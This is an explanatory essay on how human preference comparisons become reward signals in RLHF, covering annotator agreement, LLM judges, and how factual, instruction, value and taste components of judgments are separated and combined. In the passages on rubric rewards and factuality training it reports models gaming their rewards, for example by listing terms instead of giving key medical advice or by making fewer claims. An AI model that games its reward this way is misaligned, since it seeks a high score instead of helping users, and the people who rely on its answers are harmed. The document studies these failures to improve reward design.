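# Which parts of a preference judgment are comprehension and which are value-laden

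## How human comparisons become a training signal

Companies train language models in stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is not always a good answer, so in later stages developers train the model on judgments of its answers. The most common kind is the preference judgment, in which an annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads one prompt and two answers and decides which answer is better. Training a model on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

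A preference judgment is a single bit of data, but an annotator can reach it for different reasons. One answer may contain a false statement, ignore half of the request, or be blunt where the other is tactful. A better-informed annotator would catch more false statements and ignored requests, but it is much less clear that information settles how blunt an answer should be. How much of the judging developers can hand over to larger models depends partly on which parts of the judgment rest on understanding and which on what the judge cares about.

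### From one choice to a trained model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts and its environment returns a numerical reward, such as points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that reward with the judgments of a person, who compared two short stretches of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models. They called the result InstructGPT, and the three steps they used to train it became the standard method.

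First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

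In the third step, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, and the penalty grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. They do this partly because, as Stiennon and colleagues explain, a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Developers can also skip the third step, generate many answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

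The recipe worked well enough that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The second step also requires little of annotators because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, judging is far easier than writing. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one.

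### The Bradley-Terry model

Annotators supply choices and a reward model has to supply scores. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 2. The gap is 1 and exp(-1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

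Fitting uses the formula to work out scores from the annotators' choices. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the choice the annotator actually made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores until the total penalty over the whole dataset is as low as the program can get it.

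If 70% of annotators choose answer A and 30% choose B, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A but wavers, or 70% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A gap near zero is just as ambiguous. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" should score about the same because nobody has reason to prefer either. Two answers that split a population evenly on a moral question would also score about the same.

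The formula predicts annotators' choices well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward models at the AI company Anthropic on new comparisons. For models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, annotators' choices closely matched the percentages the formula predicted. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The match broke down at the much higher scores that reinforcement learning eventually reaches.

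### One label from several annotators

Much of the early data had only one label per comparison, so there was nothing to merge. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, collected a single label for most comparisons to save money. When several people label the same pair, the more common approach, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, is to give each item one "hard" label, typically the plurality or majority choice. The alternative, used in the experiments of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), is a soft label that keeps the proportions. A 2–1 vote then enters training as two thirds, whereas a hard label would make it identical to a 3–0 vote.

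Discarding the third vote treats the outvoted annotator as mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, disputes that assumption. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This fits the view that dissenters slipped, but a lasting difference of opinion would produce nearly the same figures. Suppose that for every pair, 83% of people, researchers included, really prefer one summary and 17% the other. Two people drawn at random would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time. The gain from voting is therefore no evidence that the dissenters were wrong.

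### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators make the same choice. It flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, which means their agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

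Chance agreement can be well above 50%. Two annotators who each label items "acceptable" nine times in ten, at random, will agree on 82% of them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a real example in which four language models graded legal answers. They agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, but chance agreement was 74.7%, so kappa, in a version for more than two judges, was only 0.379. On correctness, with the same chance rate, they agreed 94.2% of the time, and kappa was 0.771.

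*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much acceptance a forced choice conceals, but its vote counts don't show that a shared outlook lies behind the discarded answers. The study asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people to a prompt. In 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers won a majority, so naming one winner would discard another answer that most raters also accepted. However, participants accepted about 65% of all the answers, and people accepting answers at random at that rate would produce two or more majority winners in about 80% of prompts. The claim of a shared outlook therefore depends on the reasons that participants wrote down.

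The early RLHF papers reported raw agreement. The last column below adjusts it assuming that chance agreement was 50%, an assumption that is only rough where annotators could also declare ties.

| Work | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
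| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled none of it | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26 |

Some of the spread probably comes from how each team ran the work. The two OpenAI teams wrote detailed instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Agreement also varies with the difficulty of the comparison. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the closest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on pairs they had discussed together. Discussion can raise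 agreement by exposing an error that someone missed or by establishing a shared rule about what to value, and the 95% figure doesn't separate these two effects.

Later teams raised agreement by filtering. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators score most pairs of answers from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three scores closest to one another and averaged them. If the scores were -3, -1, 2 and 3, they dropped the -3, and then dropped the pair because the other three were still too far apart. This filter raised kappa, weighted so that wide disagreements count for more, from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing pairs that averaged roughly zero raised it to 0.878, again without any annotator changing their mind. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that filtering excluded about half of all annotations for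 the ratings in the parent dataset.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed pairs with large disagreements from a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reasoning that either the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important. The first explanation concerns values or taste and the second concerns comprehension, but the same filter removes both kinds of disagreement. Whether filtering helps is not settled. Reward models trained on the NVIDIA data reached the top of the public rankings, but Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering their own labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

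### Labels from models, and scaling

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so language models now supply many labels instead. An LLM judge is a language model that receives judging instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict or a grade. Two widely used 2023 datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, took their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues instead hired more than 6,400 human annotators, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. They argued, in part, that the companies with the strongest models were still paying human specialists to annotate in 2025. Developers can also label some pairs without a human or LLM judge, for example by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one, or by using a short program to check whether an answer followed an instruction to write in lowercase.

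An LLM judge can agree with some groups of people more than others. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three open models on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. All three models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items, depending on the model. The models were small enough to run on one workstation, and stronger judges may be more consistent. Still, a claim that a judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans were compared with the judge.

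A judge model might improve with scaling, which means increasing its size, its training data or the computation it uses when it judges. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of points each time they multiplied the size or the data by a given factor. Accuracy here means how often the models predicted the crowdworkers' choices, so where crowdworkers overlook a mistake, a more accurate model will tend to overlook it too. In one test, the reward models compared two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. They scored a polished reply that got the number of electors wrong far higher than one in which the assistant admitted it didn't know. The researchers had written the pair by hand, so it was unlike the training data, which may account for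 part of the failure.

### What the annotator was judging

A single score doesn't record the reasons behind it, and there are signs that annotators asked for one overall verdict are answering different questions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the extra disagreement on the overall question probably came from workers who saw the same merits and faults but combined them differently, though narrower questions may also be easier to answer.

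As an example, Stiennon and colleagues print a comparison chosen from ten that divided their workers. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. She adds that her bridal party is hard to organise. Summary A covers both worries but adds a doubt about whether to try on dresses at all, which she never expressed. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four workers chose A and three chose B. Under a majority vote, the reward model would be trained to score A higher. The vote would not record whether the four missed the invented doubt, or noticed it and cared more about the gist.

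## Three judgments inside one preference

An invented case, where the facts aren't in dispute, makes it easier to separate the possible reasons for a split like the one over the wedding-dress summaries. A user has been taking an antidepressant for depression, feels better, and asks whether to stop. They want the answer in under 100 words.

The medical facts come from *Depression in adults*, a guideline from NICE, which advises the health service in England. People may need to keep taking an antidepressant for at least six months after their symptoms have gone. Those who want to stop should talk to whoever prescribed it, and usually have to lower the dose in stages. Most people stop successfully, but stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep in some people.

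Suppose a model produces four answers:

- The false answer is friendly and 60 words long. It contains the claim that the user can stop today because antidepressants don't cause withdrawal symptoms.
- The long answer gets everything right and runs to 150 words.
- The see-your-doctor answer reads: "I'm glad you feel better. Please see the doctor who prescribed your medication before you change anything. Stopping too soon can raise the risk of relapse, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Your doctor can advise whether it's time and plan a gradual reduction."
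- The your-choice answer reads: "Most people stop successfully, but there are risks to weigh. Continuing may make a relapse less likely. Long-term use can bring side effects and make stopping harder. If you stop, reduce the dose gradually with your prescriber, because stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep. Which risk matters more to you is your decision."

To check factual entailment, a judge decides whether the claims in an answer follow from the evidence. The false answer fails this check, and a judge can see why without having an opinion about how cautious medical advice should be. To check instructions, a judge decides whether an answer follows the prompt, and the long answer fails because it runs 50 words over the limit. Each answer passes the check that the other fails, so an annotator can be good at one check and poor at the other. The two checks make up the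 comprehension component of the judgment, the part on which better-informed judges should converge.

Neither check separates the two remaining answers, which are both accurate and short and both mention the prescriber and the gradual reduction. Choosing between them is a value tradeoff. The see-your-doctor answer does more to protect a user who might act rashly, while the your-choice answer does more to respect a user who can weigh the risks. Two psychiatrists who know the guideline thoroughly could still choose differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, where a user feels tired and can't concentrate. The best reply depends on how an annotator ranks accuracy, referral to experts and the patient's peace of mind.

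### Taste and missing information

An annotator might also choose between the last two answers based on taste rather than caution or respect. Taste is a liking for a length, format or style that mainly concerns the person reading the answer. If one answer were a list and the other a paragraph, someone who likes lists might pick the list. *Diverging Preferences* groups such disagreements under "response style", along with differences over technical complexity and the merits of creative writing. In one of its examples, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply is 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake.

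Taste differs from a value tradeoff in who bears the consequences. A reader who dislikes lists is the only one affected and can ask for prose next time. Whether the user stops the drug may also matter to a partner, children and a doctor. The distinction isn't sharp, since a reader who can't follow a technical explanation has a bigger problem than an unpleasant style. It also depends on the prompt. Without the 100-word limit, preferring the short answers to the long one would be mostly taste.

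Values and taste seem to carry different information about a person. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six reward models on picking the answer a particular user would prefer. The models did better when given both the user's values and style preferences than when given only one, and better still when also told which mattered more to the user.

A judge may also lack information about what the user wants or needs. The user in the example didn't mention how long they have felt better, how many episodes of depression they have had, or whether the drug has side effects. According to NICE, frequent past episodes, leftover symptoms and continuing stress all make relapse more likely. An annotator who pictures someone three weeks into recovery might favour the see-your-doctor answer, while another with the same values might picture someone who has been well for a year and favour the your-choice answer.

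A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open which of several reasonable things the user wants. *Diverging Preferences* gives the example of a user who tells a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply introduces itself in character, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Neither more knowledge of databases nor a clearer set of values reveals which the user had in mind, so someone has to ask the user.

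Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, measured how much missing information contributes to disagreement between physicians. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a given criterion. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each prompt. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and on 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the doubt. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Still, these labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

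### Three tests for sorting a judgment

The most basic test is whether two annotators who disagree would end up agreeing if they had all the relevant facts, the request, the full text of both answers and plenty of time. If they would, their disagreement came from a difference in comprehension. This thought experiment is related to philosophical theories that define the right choice as the one an ideally informed judge would make. Researchers can only approximate the test, by supplying evidence or letting annotators talk to each other.

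They also have to make sure the agreement comes from information. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a research team that classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked so hard on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed because they followed the same rulebook, but few viewers would have agreed with them.

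A quicker test is whether the answer can be checked without relying on the judge's opinion. Whether an answer has fewer than 100 words can be checked with a word counter, and whether withdrawal symptoms exist can be checked against medical evidence. Kraus and Kroll arrange labelling tasks on a scale that starts with such cases. When people count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means that someone made a mistake. Tasks with clear guidelines that still leave room for doubt, such as labelling an ambiguous photograph, are in the middle. Tasks such as identifying sexist language are at the far end, where people draw on their own background and beliefs, and researchers should keep the disagreement as data.

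Another useful test is whether the right answer changes with the person affected. If a different user sent the same prompt, stopping suddenly could still cause withdrawal symptoms, but the better of the two short answers might change.

| Judgment | Would informed judges converge? | Is there a separate answer key? | Does it change with the person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms | Yes | Yes, medical evidence | No |
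| The answer has fewer than 100 words | Yes | Yes, a word count | No |
| The see-your-doctor answer is better than the your-choice answer | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| A list is nicer to read than a paragraph | No | No | Yes, with the reader |
| This user has a high risk of relapse | Largely, given the user's history | In part | Yes |

The tests give conflicting results for the risk of relapse. Two psychiatrists with the same medical file would probably give similar estimates, but the risk varies from person to person, which makes it look like a matter of values. People differ in their circumstances as well as their priorities, so variation between them doesn't always reflect values. A better version of the test compares two users with the same medical history but different priorities.

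Answer keys can mislead too. NICE recommends that clinicians advise patients who want to stop treatment to talk to their prescriber. A judge who used the guideline as a key might mark the see-your-doctor answer as correct, and so treat a value tradeoff as a factual question. But the committee that wrote the recommendation had to weigh goods against one another. The guideline also recommends that patient and clinician decide together whether to continue treatment, based on the patient's needs and preferences, which fits the your-choice answer at least as well. When the tests conflict, convergence should decide, because it is the definition of comprehension used here. The other two tests are quick ways to guess the result of the convergence thought experiment.

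### How firm the split is

The split is an analytical tool, not an established standard. An annotator who picks an answer in 30 seconds may well not go through three separate steps.

But people who build tests for reward models draw similar lines. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12 test sets into "adversarial", "objective" and "subjective" groups. The objective group contains mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following, so it largely overlaps with the comprehension component. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separates prompts with one correct answer, such as a question about the capital of France, from prompts with several, such as a question about the best season. Annotators put 106 of 150 answer pairs, drawn from six preference datasets, in the second group. That group mixes values, taste and underspecification, so the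 figure doesn't show the share of each.

There are other reasonable ways to classify disagreements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts them by whether they arise in the data, the task design or the annotators. Its annotator category includes both errors and preferences, which the split used here separates. A manager who wants to know what to fix in an annotation project may find the survey's version more useful. The split into components is meant to identify what kind of input would resolve a disagreement.

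Sorting real criteria is also harder than sorting invented examples. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models label HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only about 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 91% of the criteria normative, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled 71% normative.

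In the same study, value-laden criteria produced more disagreement, but the effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation. This counts against the view that values cause most disagreement, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covered only 34 criteria, most of them classified as normative, and relied on labels on which the models disagreed.

### Gates and weights

In an idealised form, the score of an answer would be

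score = F × I × (w1v1 + w2v2 + ... + wnvn)

F is 1 if the answer passes the factual check and 0 if it fails, and I is scored the same way for the instruction check. Each v measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer serves one good, and each w is that good's weight. The weights add up to 1. The false answer scores 0 because F is 0, and the long answer scores 0 because I is 0.

For the other two answers, suppose only two goods matter, protecting the user from harm and respecting the user's right to decide. The see-your-doctor answer scores 0.9 on protection and 0.4 on respect. The your-choice answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the your-choice answer wins 0.75 to 0.65. If the weight on protection is 0.7, the see-your-doctor answer wins 0.75 to 0.69. The two tie when that weight is 0.625.

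Evidence can change the scores in this calculation. If a study found that many readers of the your-choice answer then stopped their medication abruptly, that answer's score for protection should fall. But no study of readers could establish that protection deserves a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5.

The form of the equation also contains a value choice. F and I are gates, so nothing else in the answer can make up for failing either one. The goods in the brackets are weighted, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Buyl and colleagues take a similar contrast from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that rules apply in an all-or-nothing fashion while principles have to be weighed.

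Suppose the long answer's extra 50 words let it serve both goods so well that, with equal weights, the bracket comes to 0.95, against 0.75 for the your-choice answer. If exceeding the limit subtracts a fixed penalty, the long answer still wins whenever the penalty is below 0.20. Under a gate, it loses even to the reply "Ask your doctor." A word count can establish that the answer broke the limit, but how much that matters depends on whether the user meant the limit strictly and how much a developer values strict obedience.

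The factual gate raises the same problem. Denying that withdrawal symptoms exist could hurt someone, but getting the year of a drug's approval wrong probably couldn't. A gate that shuts on any false claim treats the two errors alike. Whoever builds a more lenient gate has to decide how serious an error must be to shut it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal reward that uses only weights, with accuracy counting for far more than politeness in questions of knowledge. A large enough weight has nearly the same effect as a gate. If the other qualities together can add at most 1 point and accuracy is worth more than 1, every accurate answer beats every inaccurate one. But when all the answers are wrong, the weighted reward still ranks them, while the gate gives each of them 0, so a model in training learns nothing from comparing them.

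Working systems use both devices. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images. Their reward multiplies a content gate, a format gate and a weighted sum, which is almost the idealised form. The content gate shuts if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They chose a gate because, in a plain sum, good performance on additional criteria could offset a failure on an essential one. But someone, or some model, has to label each criterion "essential" or "additional", and the limit of two partial failures could have been one or three.

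*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A reply with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, slightly less than a fully safe reply with 0.5 for helpfulness. Safety here means compliance with OpenAI's content policy, which reflects the company's view of acceptable risk. OpenAI therefore uses a value judgment as a gate where the idealised form uses facts and instructions, which shows that a criterion can act as a gate without being factual.

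The choice can change what a model learns. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria whose results they added up. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups and counted a group only if every criterion in it was met. This recovered about a third of the loss.

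An experiment on the untrained model's answers helps explain the fall. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain more by adding terms than it lost by omitting that advice. Even the full method, which also added conditions that void a group, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model. Another language model, not clinicians, scored the answers.

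Gates don't help everywhere. In the same study, with the same small model, the full method beat the plain sum on two writing tests but fell slightly behind it on two science tests. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) found that accept-or-reject gates worked better than merging the same criteria into the score, both on medical questions and on revising paragraphs, where the model trained on the merged score stopped making revisions. But in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a gate on the logic and factual accuracy of each reasoning step had no effect. The researchers point out that all the steps that passed were still combined into a single number before training. These results can help a developer predict what a gate will do, but they don't settle which failures should disqualify a response.

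### Predicting values and settling them

A model can learn what people value and predict their choices without sharing their values, so this knowledge doesn't seem to replace the value component. In a check on *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), researchers told participants which of two values a user preferred and asked which of two options that user would pick. The participants gave the expected answer in 91% of 200 trials, and they didn't need to share the user's values to do so.

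Padmakumar and colleagues separated prediction from personal preference in a similar way. They asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so an annotator could favour answer A and still predict that only two in ten would agree. They also had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each pair in their training data, then used the votes to train a reward model to be less decisive where they were split. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The annotators' estimates are guesses, but a large enough survey could establish the true proportion, and better models may predict it more accurately.

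Suppose a model predicts perfectly that 70% of users prefer the your-choice answer and 70% of psychiatrists prefer the see-your-doctor answer. The developer still has to choose whether to follow the users, follow the psychiatrists, or give each user the answer that user would prefer. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method amounts to a majority vote and leaves open how to combine conflicting preferences and represent minorities fairly.

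Giving each user what they prefer works well for taste, because the user is the main person affected. It works less well for the antidepressant example. A user who badly wants to stop taking the drug might prefer the false answer, and an accurate model of that user would predict that preference. Even if the user knows all the facts, a relapse could also harm a partner or children who never saw the prompt. A model may be able to predict what each of them would want, but someone still has to decide how much their wishes should count against the user's.

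## Judging whether an answer is true and supported

A factual check is easy when an answer makes a single false claim, but most answers make many claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. The systems' answers averaged between 26 and 41 pieces of information, and about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict of true or false would not distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented.

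Researchers usually check a long answer in four steps. They split it into individual claims and search for evidence on each one. Then they decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither, and combine the verdicts into a score. A person or a language model can do any of these steps.

The your-choice answer includes the sentence "If you stop, reduce the dose gradually with your prescriber, because stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep." This sentence contains three checkable claims, one for each symptom, and the NICE guideline supports all three. The advice to reduce the dose gradually isn't a factual claim, so it isn't checked, but "NICE recommends reducing the dose gradually" would be.

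Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check the biographies against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. The score for an answer is simple:

score = supported claims / all claims

InstructGPT averaged 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

An answer about a drug with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8, whether the two errors are the years the drug was approved and went on sale or its starting and maximum doses. Min and colleagues state that they give every claim equal weight. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well, but medical advice fits them less well.

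They also automated the check, and the best versions came within two percentage points of the human averages. Some of that accuracy came from errors cancelling out. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts than a method built on a smaller model, but it tended to accept unsupported ones, while the smaller model made mistakes in both directions. Cancelling errors do little harm when ranking systems, but they matter more in training, where each answer gets its own reward.

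### Choices inside the procedure

Checking an answer claim by claim requires deciding how finely to split it. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the splitting. For each sentence, the model finds the part that could be checked against evidence and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. It then notes relations that a split might destroy, such as cause or attribution, and writes out the claims. The model first learned from examples produced by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that met a quality checklist, and for claims that led a separate verifying model to the right verdict.

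Across six test settings, this method reached a macro-F1 of 71.75%. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported cases equal weight, even if one kind is much more common. The splitting prompt from *FActScore* reached 65.51% and produced 22.92 claims per input, compared with 8.14 for the trained model. Very fine splitting produces trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which cost money to check and can inflate the score because they are easy to get right.

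Coarse splitting can hide errors, because a search on a whole paragraph is less likely to find the one document that refutes a detail in it. A competing method, which used its own verifier, produced only 1.66 claims per input. Among long chatbot answers, it recognised 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A larger model alone didn't solve the problem. With the same prompt and no special training, models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 71.30% and 71.07%.

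A claim is harder to judge when the evidence doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 of them each contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were mostly claims that Wikipedia didn't mention, including that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. An encyclopedia would probably list a notable film role, so the omission is decent evidence against the first claim. It could easily leave out a donation, so the omission is weaker evidence against the second.

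Reward designs differ in how they treat claims that the retrieved documents neither support nor contradict. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two others, one that gives credit for supported claims and one that checks only whether the answer contradicts the documents. Suppose the documents support seven of an answer's ten claims and don't address the other three. The share of supported claims is 0.7, and the answer passes the contradiction check. If a document instead contradicts one of those three claims, the share is still 0.7, but the answer fails the contradiction check.

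How often a judge finds no evidence for or against a claim depends on which sources the judge checks. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked claims from model-written biographies against web search results, and then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, the automatic scorer was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It had therefore rejected many claims simply because it failed to find support for them.

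The last choice is how to combine the verdicts on individual claims. Magomere and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if every claim in it passed. For whole answers, they took the harmonic mean of the claims' probabilities, an average that low values pull down, and required it to exceed 0.5. Suppose a verifier gives nine claims a 0.95 chance of being supported and a tenth claim 0.30. The text fails if every claim has to reach 0.5, but it passes under the harmonic mean rule because the mean is 0.78. Both rules use the same probabilities and differ only in how much one doubtful claim should count against the whole text.

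### Entailment as a reward

Classifiers that judge whether one text entails another existed well before chatbots, and Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used one in place of human preference judgments. Their model summarised BBC news articles, and the classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary. In simplified form, the reward was

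reward = (1 - a) × log P(entailed) + a × log(p_start / p_new)

Here p_start and p_new are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to the summary. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the number a sets the balance between the two terms.

With *a* set to 0.1, human raters found that the article supported 56.6% of the summaries, up from 27.3% before this training. With *a* set to 0.2 and less random sampling, the figure was 39.0%. In the more strongly trained version, summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18 and reused more of the article's wording. Raters also judged that these summaries covered the important points better, so the model hadn't improved its score just by leaving things out.

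The classifier classified far more summaries as supported than the raters did, and its share rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Some of the gap is probably because the researchers told raters to answer "no" for any slight deviation. However, both shares rose by similar amounts, 31 points for the classifier and 29 for the raters. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the raters' share should have risen much less.

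Longer answers are harder to reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model can raise its share of supported claims by giving less detail. The paper's reward therefore combines a term for accuracy, an optional bonus for the number of supported claims and a language model's rating of relevance. The accuracy term is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. Amatya and colleagues observe that this term favours longer answers even without the bonus. For example, 8 supported claims out of 10 give 8/11, or 0.73, while 16 out of 20 give 16/21, or 0.76.

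Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and four other factuality methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. None of the five published results held up in full, and none of the methods made the model substantially more factual. The model trained with the accuracy-and-detail reward put true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Another method had the highest precision (the share of claims that are supported) because its model made so few claims, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography. The researchers ran each method once, with smaller budgets than the original teams, so some methods might do better at full scale.

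One remedy is to count what an answer leaves out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs precision with recall, which measures what share of the relevant, correct facts that "should ideally appear" in an answer are actually there. If an ideal answer would contain 20 facts and a model gives eight of them plus two false claims, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Evidence can establish whether each of the 20 facts is true, but deciding how many facts the ideal answer should contain, and which ones, requires a judgment about what the reader needs.

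### What human judges miss

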